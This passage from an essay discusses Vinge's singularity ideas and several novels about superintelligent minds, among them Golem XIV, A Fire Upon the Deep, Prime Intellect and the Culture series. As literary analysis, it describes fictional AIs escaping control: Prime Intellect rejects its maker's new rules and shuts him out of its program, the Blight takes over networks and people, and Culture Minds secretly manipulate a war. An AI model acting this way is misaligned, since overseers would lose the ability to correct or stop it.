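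Vinge found this possibility by thinking about the different ways people relate to animals. None of these beings need be flesh and blood, yet they might be the closest thing left to humanity. Unlike extinction, the danger could continue indefinitely and involve any number of minds. How bad it would be depends on whether the components are conscious and whether they suffer. A component that fully enjoyed its narrow work would be disturbing to think about, but it is hard to say who would be worse off. Vinge did not settle this question and relied on the reader's discomfort.

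### Good's Meta-Golden Rule

The comparison with animals reminded Vinge of the Meta-Golden Rule, which he attributed to Good and paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He clearly remembered hearing about it in the 1960s but could not find the source, and he asked readers for help in his bibliography. He was still looking when he annotated the essay ten years later.

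The rule is much older than Good. A translation of the Roman philosopher Seneca's letter on slavery, *On Master and Slave*, gives the core of his advice as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your betters." This is very close to Good's rule, but there is no evidence that he took it from Seneca. Seneca's practical reason for the rule was that fortune can turn a master into a slave, as it had turned well-born Romans into shepherds and caretakers.

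While searching, Vinge came across metalaw, a set of proposals for dealing with intelligent beings from other planets. According to Bohlander's *Metalaw*, the early writers on the subject changed the golden rule to "Do unto others as they would be done by", since another species may not want what people want. This helps when two species differ, but it assumes they are equals, while Good's rule is for unequal beings.

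In *The Chief Entities*, first published in 1965, Good (1980) imagined ancient and vastly superior beings who have left the Earth alone, perhaps because humanity is part of a galactic zoo. He thought they were probably sympathetic to all forms of life, and that it was better to live on a preserve than in a jungle. He was less hopeful about people, and expected fear of retaliation to govern their conduct in the galaxy more than ethics would until they reached "cosmic maturity".

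The Meta-Golden Rule cannot rely on fear of retaliation. The ordinary golden rule works among equals because someone who receives kindness can return it. An inferior has little to offer, and a superior may never learn how others treated their inferiors. Vinge acknowledged that the rule's game-theoretic payoff was hard to state, and said that most of his friends did not believe in the rule. A mind might follow it out of caution if it suspected that something greater was watching, but this works only for a mind unsure of its own position.

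Vinge suggested that if people were able to follow the rule, this might be some evidence of how plausible such kindness is in the universe. Human behaviour is weak evidence, because many people treat pets well and farm animals badly, and a machine would not share the evolutionary history that makes people fond of dogs.

### Intelligence amplification

Vinge argued that people could not stop the singularity but might influence how it happened. He wrote that even the largest avalanche starts with something small, though it may not be clear which push is the right one. *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a Foresight Institute chapter on the dangers of nanotechnology, expresses a stronger hope that public vigilance and political control, though imperfect, can still give technology a big push in the right direction.

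In his 2003 notes, Vinge wrote that a soft (slow) takeoff would leave time for planning and experiment, while a hard (fast) one would be very difficult to prepare for. His worst case was an arms race in which two countries surrender all human judgement in the final hours.

Vinge's 1993 essay proposed a push for intelligence amplification. He thought it was probably a much easier way to reach superhuman ability than AI, because engineers would be adding to a brain that already works instead of first finding out how it works. He also thought it was already happening, since every improvement in finding and sharing information raises people's abilities a little. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the maximum score on any written intelligence test.

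One of the research projects Vinge proposed was to let teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Programs could already beat almost all human players, but hardly anyone had studied what a person could achieve with a program's help. He hoped competition would encourage this work as it had encouraged the development of chess programs. In 2003 he noted that Kasparov had since developed matches between computer-assisted players. He had also reread Good's 1965 paper and found that Good had already proposed such teams, as part of a partnership between people and machines on the way to the ultraintelligent machine.

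Vinge also proposed connecting computers directly to the nervous system. He thought a slow link might not need precise placement, because the brain can learn to use it, and that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only through menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second but would need a huge web of precisely placed electrodes. Adding a fast channel to the brain's existing ones would be harder still. He suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might grow around the connection as they formed.

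Vinge had hoped that his discussion of intelligence amplification would reveal some clearly safer ways to reach the singularity, but he ended up sure of little more than that the proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options. An early reader had warned him that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge also thought that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human one, because millions of years of evolution have made people treat competition as deadly.

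This last point is only half convincing. A machine built from nothing would lack both the aggression and the sympathy that evolution gave people. Its motives would depend on its makers instead, and Vinge had just argued that competition pushes them towards the more dangerous designs.

Vinge returned to the problem in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, where he credited the warning about evolution to his friend Mike Gannis, who had said he would trust only one person to become a god first, and patted himself on the chest. Vinge was now somewhat more hopeful. He thought amplification might let researchers keep up as events approached the runaway, and he wanted the work to be public and to benefit as many people as possible, so that no small group would get far ahead. In 2010 he added that abrupt amplification would not be especially safe, but that amplification could also be gradual.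 By then his case for safety depended on a soft takeoff and on many people sharing the benefits, neither of which follows from the technology.

### Good and evil among minds that merge

In the last part of the essay, Vinge supposed that everything went as well as anyone could hope. People would become their own successors, those who preferred to stay unchanged would be treated kindly, and nobody would have to die. Even then, he wrote, a mind that never grew would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person" after a few thousand years. If it kept growing instead, it would eventually become so much larger that he wondered what fellow-feeling it could have with its original self.

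Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange information far faster than people can. Speech and writing carry very little information compared with what goes on inside a brain, and this keeps people's minds separate. With faster connections, minds could copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit a problem. Vinge concluded that the new era was "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes isolated, unchanging minds with slow links between them.

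Much of ordinary morality relies on this assumption. A promise binds somebody because the same person will be there later to keep it, and killing is wrong partly because it ends the only life the victim has. If one of ten nearly identical copies stops running and the others absorb its memories, it is unclear whether anyone has died. Vinge thought some ethics would still apply after the change. He saw hints of this in the Meta-Golden Rule, and perhaps in rules for distinguishing self from others by the speed of their connection.

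In *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?*, Vinge (1996) tried to make such a world less alarming by comparing it to two existing models. Bacteria of very different types exchange genes, so the losers in their competition often contribute to later solutions. Companies also compete, merge and split, but when one fails, few people die and much of its knowledge continues elsewhere. He imagined a worldwide system with billions of nodes, where large minds form to work on very hard problems and then break up into smaller ones, perhaps of human size. He conceded that this system would still be frightening because it undermines the idea of a lasting self, but thought it need not be cruel.

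Both models show how knowledge can outlive a competition, but that doesn't help individuals who want to survive it. Bacteria die in enormous numbers while their genes persist. Any mind that can suffer can be treated cruelly, however briefly it exists and whatever it later becomes part of. The single-minded components that Vinge feared could be miserable inside a larger mind that was thriving. People who stayed as they were would still be separate minds communicating by slow speech, so the old ideas of good and evil would still apply to how the new minds treated them.

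## How novelists portrayed superintelligent minds, 1981 to 1999

The editor John W. Campbell had told Vinge that nobody could write the story of a superhuman mind, but several authors tried. An author has time to polish a clever reply and also decides what happens. A character can guess a password or foresee a war because the author has arranged for the guess to be right, which makes the character's mind look successful without showing how it reasons.

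Most authors keep a superintelligent mind at a distance or give it human manners. Vinge keeps the superhuman episode in *True Names* short, Wintermute in *Neuromancer* speaks to people in the form of someone they already know, and the Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels chat like witty people. Five other works describe in more detail, and very differently, what a superhuman mind would want, how fast it would grow, what would limit it and what would happen to people.

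### A machine that lectures and then falls silent

In *Golem XIV*, the Polish writer Stanisław Lem let a superintelligent machine speak at length. He wrote the book in the early 1970s, publishing part of it in 1973 and all of it in 1981. He presented it as a scholarly edition from the future. A later Polish edition, *Golem XIV* (2019), keeps the mock title page, which names Indiana University Press and the year 2047.

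*Potwór z Massachusetts* (Bereś, 2015), a critic's essay on the book, summarises Golem's invented history. The Pentagon commissions the computer in about 2025 as an "Ultimate Strategist" that could command American forces in a total war. Golem loses interest in war, takes up philosophy and gives lectures to scientists.

In one lecture, Golem tells people that evolution did not aim to produce them. Living bodies exist to carry the genetic code from one generation to the next, and intelligence arose as a by-product. In another, Golem explains that wide gaps separate levels of intelligence, and a mind that wants to cross one has to rebuild itself without knowing whether it will survive. Eventually Golem stops speaking, and the scientists cannot tell whether it has crossed a gap, broken down or died.

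These gaps are an obstacle that Good did not consider in his argument for an intelligence explosion. A machine that cares about its present aims has a reason not to redesign itself if the new version might have different ones.

Lem dealt with the writing problem partly by telling readers, in instructions for people who talk to Golem, that the machine has no personality and adopts one for their benefit. The ideas it expresses were often Lem's. *Golem XIV*, a page on his official website, Lem.pl, quotes him as saying that many of the machine's views on the "accidental creation of man" were his own, expressed with more emphasis. In a remark quoted in the site's *Votum separatum*, he said he could state his boldest thoughts by putting them into "the iron mouth of a computer".

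Golem's arguments therefore cannot go beyond what Lem could think of, but Lem could make Golem seem far ahead of its listeners by giving it ideas that most readers had not met. The website overstates Lem's originality when it credits him with the theory of the selfish gene a few years before Richard Dawkins's 1976 book. The biologist W. D. Hamilton had published much of the underlying mathematics in 1964, though few readers of fiction would have known that.

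In *Rozum wyzwolony*, Owczarek (2019) reads Golem as an example of a technological singularity. Golem's story fits only half of Vinge's sense of the term. A mind greater than any person's arrives, but human life goes on much as before because Golem wants knowledge and has little use for people. Golem tells them that they will one day have to choose between staying human and becoming more intelligent.

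### Intelligence that grows in the body

Greg Bear published the story "Blood Music" in *Analog* in June 1983 and expanded it into a novel in 1985. Its hero, the biotechnologist Vergil Ulam, turns his own white blood cells into tiny computers. According to a 1985 review in *Kirkus Reviews*, he uses the cells' DNA as the computer, and his cultures become as intelligent as mice. When his employer orders him to destroy them, he injects them into himself, and the other cells in his body start to work together too.

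A single cell as clever as a mouse is hard to believe. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, which would have 70 billion connections at 1,000 each. The DNA in a human cell stores about 6 billion bits, less than one bit for every ten of those connections. A community of trillions of cells is more plausible, because each cell could do a small part of the thinking.

The cells could also multiply quickly. Starting from one cell, daily division would produce the tens of trillions in a human body in about 45 days, and Bear's cells save time by changing Vergil's existing cells. At first they don't know that anything exists outside him. They explore his body, mend his eyesight and rebuild his bones, and only later discover other people.

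Bear avoids writing superhuman conversation by mostly showing what the cells do. The narrator of the original story, a doctor and friend of Vergil's, kills Vergil but already carries the cells. By the end, the narrator's body has merged with his wife's, and he expects the cells to reach the lakes and seas within weeks. In the novel, the cells transform most of North America, and Hawley's *Blood Music* (2019) describes an ending in which thought can reshape reality.

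Superhuman people had appeared in earlier fiction, such as Stapledon's *Odd John* (1935). HILOBROW's *Diamond Age 75 (6)* counts Bear among the first to explore how biological nanotechnology might speed up human evolution. Classics of Science Fiction's *Group Read 27* (2022) calls Bear's "Blood Music" one of the best fictional examples of "gray goo", a name for tiny replicators that consume everything. The name fits how Bear's cells spread better than what they do to people, because the cells preserve the memories of many of the people they dissolve, while Drexler's dangerous replicators have no minds. Like Moravec's uploads, the story raises the question of whether those people survive.

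The Kirkus reviewer called the story "splendid" and the novel "woefully ragged and aimless". This is only one review, but Campbell might have expected the difference, because the story can end as the cells take over, while the novel has to continue into a world they control.

Ted Chiang's "Understand" (1991) puts the reader inside the mind of a man whose intelligence is growing. Leon Greco, a designer of holograms, receives a drug called hormone K to repair his brain after an accident. David's Book World's *Ted Chiang* describes Greco's greater intelligence as an unexpected side effect. He later takes more of the drug than his doctors gave him. The fourth injection causes violent convulsions, which leave his tongue bitten bloody and his throat raw from screaming, according to *notes on Ted Chiang's Understand*.

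Leon tells the story himself, and his prose becomes more abstract and technical as the doses take effect. Thomas Disch had used a similar method in *Camp Concentration* (1968), whose narrator keeps a diary while a disease makes him brilliant and slowly kills him.

Ted Chiang's "Understand" (1991) shows its narrator's superintelligence only in part. Readers can follow Leon as he escapes government agents, reads people's intentions from their posture and controls his own body in detail. He also designs a language that can express everything he knows, including the workings of his own mind, but Chiang does not include any sentences written in it.

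Leon wants to see ever larger patterns because he finds them beautiful. The drug that made him superhumanly intelligent has done the same for another patient, Reynolds, who wants to save the world. Reynolds considers Leon a threat to his plans and kills him with a spoken word that destroys Leon's mind when he understands it. Ordinary people notice almost none of this, and their future now depends on whether Reynolds's plans are as good as he believes.

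The human brain limits both men, and Leon thinks he would have to connect his brain to a computer to become much more intelligent. Bowdoin College's *Dissecting the Neuroscience Behind Ted Chiang's "Understand"*, a post on a course website, questions Chiang's explanation that hormone K works by adding connections between neurons. The doubt is reasonable because young children have more of these connections than adults, and the brain removes many of them as it matures.

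### A galaxy that limits thought

In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge wanted to put godlike minds and ordinary people in the same story. He divided the galaxy into Zones of Thought, where different laws of nature permit different levels of intelligence. EBSCO, in its guide to the novel, compares their shape to a child's spinning top. From the centre outwards, they are:

- **The Unthinking Depths**, where even human-level thought is impossible.
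- **The Slow Zone**, which contains the Earth. People can think normally, but nothing travels faster than light and nobody can build a superhuman machine.
- **The Beyond**, where ships and messages can travel faster than light, machines work much better and thousands of intelligent species trade with one another.
- **The Transcend**, where superintelligent beings called Powers live.

*Two Vernor Vinge Book Reviews* quotes a character who compares the lower zones to "a deep of ocean". The beings at the surface can fish in the water and sometimes poison its upper levels, but they cannot effectively reach the creatures at the bottom. This lets Vinge control how much superhuman help or danger his characters meet by moving them between zones. He told Blaschke that the Zones provide "a very tunable restriction on progress".

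Vinge's zones also give him a setting where AI always fails. He wrote in 1998 that technical progress in the Slow Zone levels off after a few hundred years, so people there look back on the late twentieth century as the "era of failed dreams". He set a prequel, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), entirely in this zone. As *A Finite Future* (2011) points out, its characters have never been anywhere else and assume the limits are how the universe works. They cannot tell whether better engineers could have succeeded.

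Nobody in either novel knows who made the Zones. In 1998 Vinge gave them as an example of a superhuman creation that people might not recognise as intelligent and might mistake for a force of nature.

Many species in the Beyond hope to become Powers. But a Power rarely stays in contact with lesser beings for more than about ten years, and they cannot tell whether it has died or become something they can't perceive. Lem's scientists are in the same position when Golem falls silent. The limited contact also helps the plot, because Powers that stayed interested in the Beyond would soon run it.

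The Blight, the novel's villain, is an exception because it stays and reaches downwards. Humans from a colony called the Straumli Realm release it after finding an ancient archive just inside the Transcend, which they hope will make them rich. They follow the archive's instructions and rebuild a hostile mind by running programs they do not fully understand. TV Tropes describes this as a trap that the Blight set when it was last active, billions of years earlier.

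The researchers realise their mistake too late. As *A Book to Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction* (2017) recounts, they try to escape in two ships. The Blight destroys one, while the other carries the expedition's sleeping children and a possible remedy towards the Slow Zone. The Blight completes its final growth in hours at most, then takes months to spread through the Beyond. It takes over computer networks and then people, whom it operates like limbs. Vinge's 1993 essay describes a similar fate, in which superhuman minds use roughly human-level ones as components.

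The remedy pushes the Slow Zone outwards until it covers the Blight. Humanity survives, but the Slow Zone also covers a large part of the Beyond, where starships stop working and whole civilisations lose the machines they depend on.

Vinge shows the Powers mostly through what others say about them. Much of the news arrives as messages on a galactic network modelled on Usenet, whose writers argue, guess and are often wrong. One Power speaks through Pham Nuwen, a human it has rebuilt from old remains. When the Blight kills that Power, fragments of the Power's knowledge remain in Pham's mind, and he acts on them without understanding why he is certain.

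In 1998 Vinge described a superhuman mind that would work in a similar way. Its conscious part might be no deeper than a person's, while vast unconscious processes supplied it with "extraordinarily good 'intuition'". Such a mind is much easier to write, because the author can give it correct hunches without explaining them. Vinge offered this only as a possibility, and he still felt that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

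Vinge could write more freely about how a mind changes as it grows by starting below the human level. The Tines, the doglike aliens whom the children meet, think in packs. A single animal is not much cleverer than a dog, but a group of about four to eight, exchanging thoughts by sound, makes one person. Vinge later argued that speeding up a dog's mind would not give it human insight, but joining several minds together might, judging by his portrayal of the Tines.

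### A machine that keeps its rules

Unlike Vinge's hostile Blight, the machine in *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* does everything for people's good. The American programmer Roger Williams outlined the novel in 1982 and wrote it in 1994. According to Kris Yotam's wiki, it first appeared in 2002 on the website Kuro5hin.

In Williams's novel, a computer scientist named Lawrence builds Asimov's three laws into Prime Intellect, which runs on ten million processors that signal to one another faster than light. In *Technical Background*, Williams counts each processor as a thousand neurons, for a total of ten billion, which was his estimate for the human brain. Moravec's estimate was ten times higher. The processors are also more than 10,000 times faster than nerve cells.

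In the second chapter of *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, Williams describes how the machine gets out of control:

1. The company that paid for Prime Intellect threatens to shut it down because it refuses military work. Looking for a way to be useful, the machine studies test data on its own chips and discovers, in less than a minute, how to move matter anywhere.
2. It explores a nearby hospital and finds Caroline Hubert, aged 106, dying from an overdose of morphine. The first law forbids it to let her die, so it restarts her heart and removes the drug and her tumours.
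3. Lawrence tries to add new rules. Prime Intellect accepts a ban on altering people without permission and another on reading their minds. It rejects a ban on changing their surroundings without permission, because this conflicts with a duty it is already carrying out under the first law.
4. It needs more computing power to keep Caroline alive, so it copies its circuits into a block of silicon. In about 20 minutes it has a new processor nearly ten times as powerful as the original machine.
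5. It reads a medical encyclopaedia and learns that old age will kill everyone unless something stops it.

Prime Intellect never rebels. It judges each proposed rule by the rules it already has, so it must reject any change that would stop it from saving a life. It soon shuts Lawrence out of its program. He could have tried the circuit breakers earlier, but he could not bring himself to destroy what he had made. In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams blames him for this, and for building a machine with no ethical system beyond immediate human desires.

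Almost six centuries later, people live in a simulated world without death, disease or shortages. Prime Intellect has found 400 planets with alien life and stopped all activity on them because the aliens might one day threaten people. Lawrence's definition of "human" left aliens out, so even a tiny risk to humans outweighs any harm to the aliens.

Williams expresses these decisions as numbers. For any action, Prime Intellect divides the harm of acting by the harm of not acting, and it must act if the result is below one. The ratio for undoing the change to the world is 4.6. Caroline, now young and immortal, lowers it to 1.12 by arguing that the people who have had the machine endlessly stimulate their brains' pleasure centres are no longer human. If so, the machine has in effect killed them, and everyone else will eventually join them.

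Lawrence agrees with her, and the figure falls to 1.002. When he asks Prime Intellect to stimulate his pleasure centre, the figure falls to 0.999. The law now requires the machine to restore the old world, but it lacks the resources, and the system breaks down. Lawrence and Caroline find themselves in an empty wilderness, apparently mortal again. Williams later suggested that the machine might have arranged even this, because it had learned that people need more than they ask for.

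Caroline's argument works because, after centuries of people changing their bodies and habits, Prime Intellect no longer has a clear idea of what a human being is. In practice, it treats as human any mind that gives it wishes to satisfy. Caroline objects that this is circular, since the laws then tell the machine to serve whatever it already serves. This vagueness lets her break the machine, but it could also have led the machine to exclude some people from protection.

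Williams thought his own account of how Lawrence builds the machine was unrealistic. He doubted that anyone would understand a real AI well enough to install Asimov's laws, and expected that people would instead educate such machines through something like a childhood. This weakens the novel as a forecast, but badly chosen goals could cause similar trouble however the machine acquired them.

### Speeds, limits and goals compared

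| Work | What the mind wants | How fast it grows | What limits it | What becomes of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Golem XIV* | Knowledge | In separate jumps | Dangerous gaps between levels of intelligence | Golem leaves them alone |
| "Blood Music" and the novel | To explore and improve its surroundings | Spreads within weeks | At first, ignorance of the world outside the body | The cells absorb most of those they reach |
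| "Understand" | Leon wants insight, and Reynolds wants to save the world | With each injection | The human brain | Most notice nothing |
| *A Fire Upon the Deep* | The Blight wants control | Wakes within hours and spreads over months | The Zones | The Blight enslaves some, and the remedy strands many others |
| *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* | To obey its three laws | Nearly tenfold in about 20 minutes | Its laws, and later a shortage of resources | They become immortal and have nothing left to work for |

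Novelists chose how quickly their machines advanced to suit their plots. In Williams's 1982 outline, getting from faster-than-light signals to control over the universe took a couple of thousand years. In the novel he wrote twelve years later, the machine makes the crucial discovery in under a minute, though he had no new evidence about AI that called for the change.

Perrigo's *Ted Chiang* quotes Chiang as saying that a computer that makes itself superintelligent is "a really interesting story idea", but that he finds it "jarring" when people talk about it as a real prospect.

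The most powerful minds in these books also depend on invented physics. Bear's cells reshape reality, Vinge's Powers need the Transcend, and Prime Intellect can move or remake any matter because Williams assumed the universe is a computer. He later wrote that even a superintelligence cannot use powers that do not exist, and he expected a real singularity to level off well below Prime Intellect's abilities. He still thought the machines would need to manage risk carefully, because their mistakes would do more damage as their power grew.

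## Far-future societies in fiction, 1985 to 1998

Vinge believed that realistic stories about an interstellar future had become almost impossible to write. Between 1985 and 1998, five writers described societies that live with advanced minds, or consist of them. Each writer had to decide who governs, who owns the machines, whether anyone needs to work, and what happens to people who stay as they are.

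### Rival lineages in Schismatrix

*Schismatrix* (1985), by the American novelist Bruce Sterling, begins in the early twenty-third century, when people live in artificial habitats across the solar system. The Shapers, who redesign people through genetics and mental training, compete with the Mechanists, who extend their own lives with artificial organs and software. The hero, Abelard Lindsay, comes from a small republic near the Moon. Its aged rulers rely on Mechanist machines to stay alive, and they exile him after he joins a protest against them.

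No government controls all the habitats. Many states are companies, and one is a pirate ship whose few crew members hold offices such as president and senator. Lindsay survives partly by talking his way into one state after another, since a person without a state has little protection.

Over the next century and a half, the two factions split into many lineages. The Lobsters seal themselves permanently into suits and live in open space. Others redesign their bodies for the ocean under the ice of Europa, a moon of Jupiter. The factions agree to a truce when alien traders arrive and make business more attractive than war. Lindsay's old republic becomes a refuge for people who want to remain recognisably human. A long-standing agreement keeps the space dwellers away from Earth.

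In *Schismatrix*, no single mind far surpasses the rest, because each lineage develops new weaknesses along with its abilities and still has to compete for money and living space. Vinge also pictured many kinds of successor in his later comparison with the Cambrian explosion, though he did not credit Sterling.

Sterling also questioned whether intelligence helps a species survive. In his related story "Swarm" (1982), two human agents try to exploit an alien nest that normally has no intelligent members. The nest responds by growing one brilliant creature to deal with them. The creature explains that intelligent species soon vanish, and that it too will die once the nest no longer needs it.

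### Abundance in the Culture

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks invented the Culture, a civilisation with no shortages. Norman, in *The Culture of 'The Culture'*, counts ten books about it, from *Consider Phlebas* (1987) to *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012). In August 1994 the novelist Ken MacLeod posted to Usenet Banks's own account of how the Culture works. MacLeod said in Liptak's *Interview with Ken MacLeod about Iain M. Banks* that he and Banks had met at school in about 1969 or 1970.

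In *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994), the Culture has about thirty trillion people. They descend from seven or eight humanlike alien species that formed a federation about nine thousand years ago. The early stories take place between about 1300 and 2100, so the Culture has far-future technology but is not humanity's own future.

Banks argued that life in space would favour such a society:

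1. Ships and habitats must be almost self-sufficient to survive.
2. A distant government can't easily besiege them. It can destroy them, but it then loses whatever they produce and provokes more rebellion.
3. They therefore tend to become independent of governments and companies.
4. The people inside each one depend on one another and on their machinery, so they learn to cooperate.

Banks summed up the result as "socialism within, anarchy without", and thought it would emerge in the long run whatever the starting conditions. In *Why the Culture Wins*, Heath (2017) recalls a friend explaining the Culture by comparing it to the street dogs of Thailand. She said that dogs of any breed released there revert to the same universal dog within a couple of generations.

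Step 4 is the weakest, because whoever controls a habitat's air supply can use it to control everyone else. Banks accepted that repressive governments might win at first, but said that the rebels need to win only once. This assumes that a free society, once established, never becomes repressive.

Most of the Culture's people live on Orbitals, rings about three million kilometres across that spin to produce gravity. According to Banks, the matter in a planet like Earth could make 1,500 of them, each with room for 50 billion people. Together they would hold 75 trillion people, two and a half times the Culture's population. *Consider Phlebas* calls money a "crude, over-complicated and inefficient form of rationing".

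Machines do all the necessary work, and the Culture keeps most of them too simple to be conscious. Banks argued that a factory computer is no more exploited than an insect that pollinates a fruit tree. People and conscious machines supervise if they enjoy it. Banks thought a planned economy could be more productive and more moral than a market, provided that ordinary citizens constantly helped set its goals. But the Culture is little help in judging this claim, since planning is easy when there is enough of everything.

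### Government by Minds

Superintelligent AIs called Minds run the Culture's starships and most of its Orbitals, but anyone may propose a ballot on any subject. Everyone affected, human or machine, has one vote, and a Mind or lesser AI usually carries out the result. Drones, robots about as intelligent as people, have the same rights as humans. Democracy is weaker aboard ships, though Banks wrote that even the most arrogant ones "at least pretend to listen" when passengers ask for a detour.

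The Culture has no laws. People who behave badly stop getting invitations to parties. A murderer is offered treatment and gets a "slap-drone", a robot that follows them for life to prevent another murder. People who crave power can play elaborate games in virtual reality. A few AIs turn out badly and must choose between redesign, a smaller role and supervised exile.

Leaving the Culture is easy for a group that takes its own habitat or ship. When the Culture voted to fight the Idiran War, the conflict in *Consider Phlebas*, a minority of ships and habitats declared themselves neutral and split off. An individual who moves to another civilisation has to give up the Culture's technology. Contact, the section that deals with outsiders, makes sure they don't arrive with too great an advantage. Joining is less common, because the Culture fears that encouraging immigration would look like colonialism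 and drain other societies of talented people.

Votes can restrain a Mind only if it chooses to obey them or other Minds force it to. In *Excession* (1996), a secret group of Minds manipulates a cruel species called the Affront into starting a war, without asking the citizens, so that the Culture will have a reason to defeat it. Other Minds uncover the plot, but ordinary voters play almost no part. The New Atlantis essay *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* calls the Culture's philosophy liberalism on the largest possible scale and describes the Minds as its government.

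### Whether the Culture's people are pets

Banks wrote that humans and drones aboard a starship are unnecessary, and "have a status somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Horza, the hero of his earlier novel *Consider Phlebas*, fights for the Culture's enemies and makes the same criticism when he tells a Culture agent, "You're ruled by your machines" (quoted in Boucher and McAvan, 2026, *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*).

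Banks's main explanation for why the Minds keep people is that the Minds enjoy a varied universe. Their designers, who have been other AIs for almost all of the Culture's history, make them want to live, experience and understand. The Minds would consider a machine that filled the galaxy with copies of itself mad and, worse, boring. Fetlińska (2018), in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks’s Culture Series*, finds that the Minds share strong emotions with people. Banks's explanation depends on each generation of Minds giving the next similar desires, which they have reason to do as long as they approve of their own.

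Unlike pets, Culture citizens can vote, choose where to live, refuse treatment and decide how to die or live on. The Minds could read their thoughts but consider it disgraceful. In *Excession*, one ship does read minds, and the others shun it and call it an obscene name. People in the Culture punish each other with the same kind of social disapproval. The taboo protects citizens as long as nearly all Minds share it, but nobody weaker than a Mind could enforce it.

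A few people are useful to the Minds. *Consider Phlebas* includes a woman whose intuition about strategy can rival theirs, one of only a few dozen such people among trillions. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a bored champion called Gurgeh travels to an empire that awards political power through a complicated game. He beats the emperor, and the empire collapses. A drone has blackmailed him into going, and the Minds are using him without telling him the purpose of his journey.

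Most of the Culture's people feel useful only indirectly, through Contact's work with poorer civilisations. In an interview with Roberts (2014), Banks compared the Culture at its worst to a lady of the manor taking bread to the villagers, but thought this was still better than nothing. *The Revolutionary Optimism of Iain M. Banks’s Culture Novels* (2017) discusses the doubts about interference expressed in the novels. In *The State of the Art* (1989), a Contact ship studies the Earth in 1977 and decides to leave it alone so that it can be compared with worlds where the Culture does interfere. One crew member has his enhancements removed so he can live as an ordinary man, and dies in a mugging.

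Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, objected in *Amputation of Destiny* that good works cannot give life a lasting purpose, because the Minds could do them better and would eventually run out of people to rescue. He thought the Minds had replaced people as the main characters in history. He would have preferred people to grow gradually into Minds, and found it strange that they live for four hundred years without becoming any cleverer and then choose to die.

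A reader replied to Yudkowsky that trade gives the Culture's Minds an economic reason to keep people, since even a country that is worse at everything can specialise. Another reader answered with an example in which a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets a year, while a person can make one of either. Together they can make 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. If the matter and energy that support the person could run a second Mind, the two Minds could make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets. Trade therefore gives the Minds no reason to keep people when both need the same limited resources. The Culture's people are safe because the Minds like them and have resources to spare.

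Yudkowsky's complaint about purpose is strongest for people who want to do something nobody else can. Banks told Roberts that people in the Culture write and compose because they enjoy it, knowing that almost any Mind could do it better. Amateur musicians already play for enjoyment knowing that others are better, and they do not seem to find this tragic, but few of them have also had every serious decision made for them.

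Banks avoided the question of what would happen if Minds kept improving without limit. Advanced civilisations in his novels can "Sublime", or leave the material universe for a higher form of existence. Banks told Roberts that the Culture stays behind because Subliming is ultimately selfish. One of Yudkowsky's readers called Subliming a literary dodge. Like Vinge's Zones, it keeps the most powerful minds away from the characters.

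Banks also told Roberts that he had read Moravec's *Mind Children* a year or two after it came out. He was quite impressed but did not remember it changing his mind about anything, and by then he had already invented the Culture.

### One small step at a time in "The Gentle Seduction"

Banks's Culture settled into its way of life thousands of years ago. Stiegler's "The Gentle Seduction" (1989) shows how a person might come to accept such a life. The heroine loves trees and mountains and has little interest in computers. A young programmer who admires her tells her about the singularity and asks whether she would like to live forever, but she does not want to.

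Years later she takes a capsule of tiny machines because her ageing body hurts, and she becomes younger. She then tries a headband that connects her mind to computers and begins to think with their help. Leveau-Vallier (2016), in *The Gentle Seduction*, describes how each invention worries her until she tries it, after which "it just didn't seem to matter". She eventually becomes a vast mind that lives among the stars and still remembers the programmer. The publisher of Stiegler's (1990) collection *The Gentle Seduction* calls technology the "gentle seducer" in his stories.

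The steps in Stiegler's story resemble Moravec's plan to replace a brain a few neurons at a time, but they change what the heroine wants as well as what she is made of. She agrees to every step, though at the start she would have refused the result. Her later approval is not decisive, because people who take up a new habit often approve of it for reasons they acquired through the habit. Her approval counts for more than theirs because each early change brings a benefit she could have recognised beforehand, such as a body that no longer hurts.

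The pace of change also matters. Stiegler's heroine has years to get used to each change, and many people who rush ahead without her caution do not survive. In a hard takeoff, nobody would have time to try one step before deciding on the next. The story also includes little about anyone who keeps refusing, so its picture of acceptance is reassuring but leaves out what they would lose.

### Growing a citizen in Diaspora

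Greg Egan's *Diaspora* (1997) begins in 2975, when most people in the solar system are software. They live in polises, communities that run on hidden computers. One of these, Konishi, lies 200 metres under the Siberian tundra. Its citizens, unlike the Copies in *Permutation City*, do not have to buy computing power on a market. They keep backups all over the solar system.

Most citizens of Konishi have parents, but a program called the conceptory sometimes creates an orphan in order to explore new kinds of mind. Egan (1997), in *Orphanogenesis*, the novel's first chapter, describes the process in detail:

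1. The conceptory writes a "mind seed" with a billion fields of six bits each, which is about as much information as a human genome holds. It already knows which fields must stay fixed for a mind to work, and which ones produce harmless variations. For an orphan, it chooses the harmless variations at random and also changes a thousand fields that nobody has tested.
2. A simulated womb follows the seed's instructions, which mark out a space in memory and fill it with copies of the seed. Copies in different places carry out different instructions, much as cells in an embryo develop into different organs.
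3. Pulses of meaningless data run through the growing networks. The program keeps the connections where pulses arrive together and removes many of the others.
4. The young mind explores a library and learns to link images with words. After about ten minutes of outside time it knows 10,000 words, but it has no idea that it exists.
5. It finds other citizens, copies them and starts to work out what they believe. It discovers that one of the figures it can see is different, because it always knows what that figure is thinking. The figure is itself.
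6. The conceptory tests the orphan's mind for self-awareness for the 5,023rd time, and the orphan, now called Yatima, passes. The conceptory makes Yatima a citizen and gives up all control over the software that runs it.

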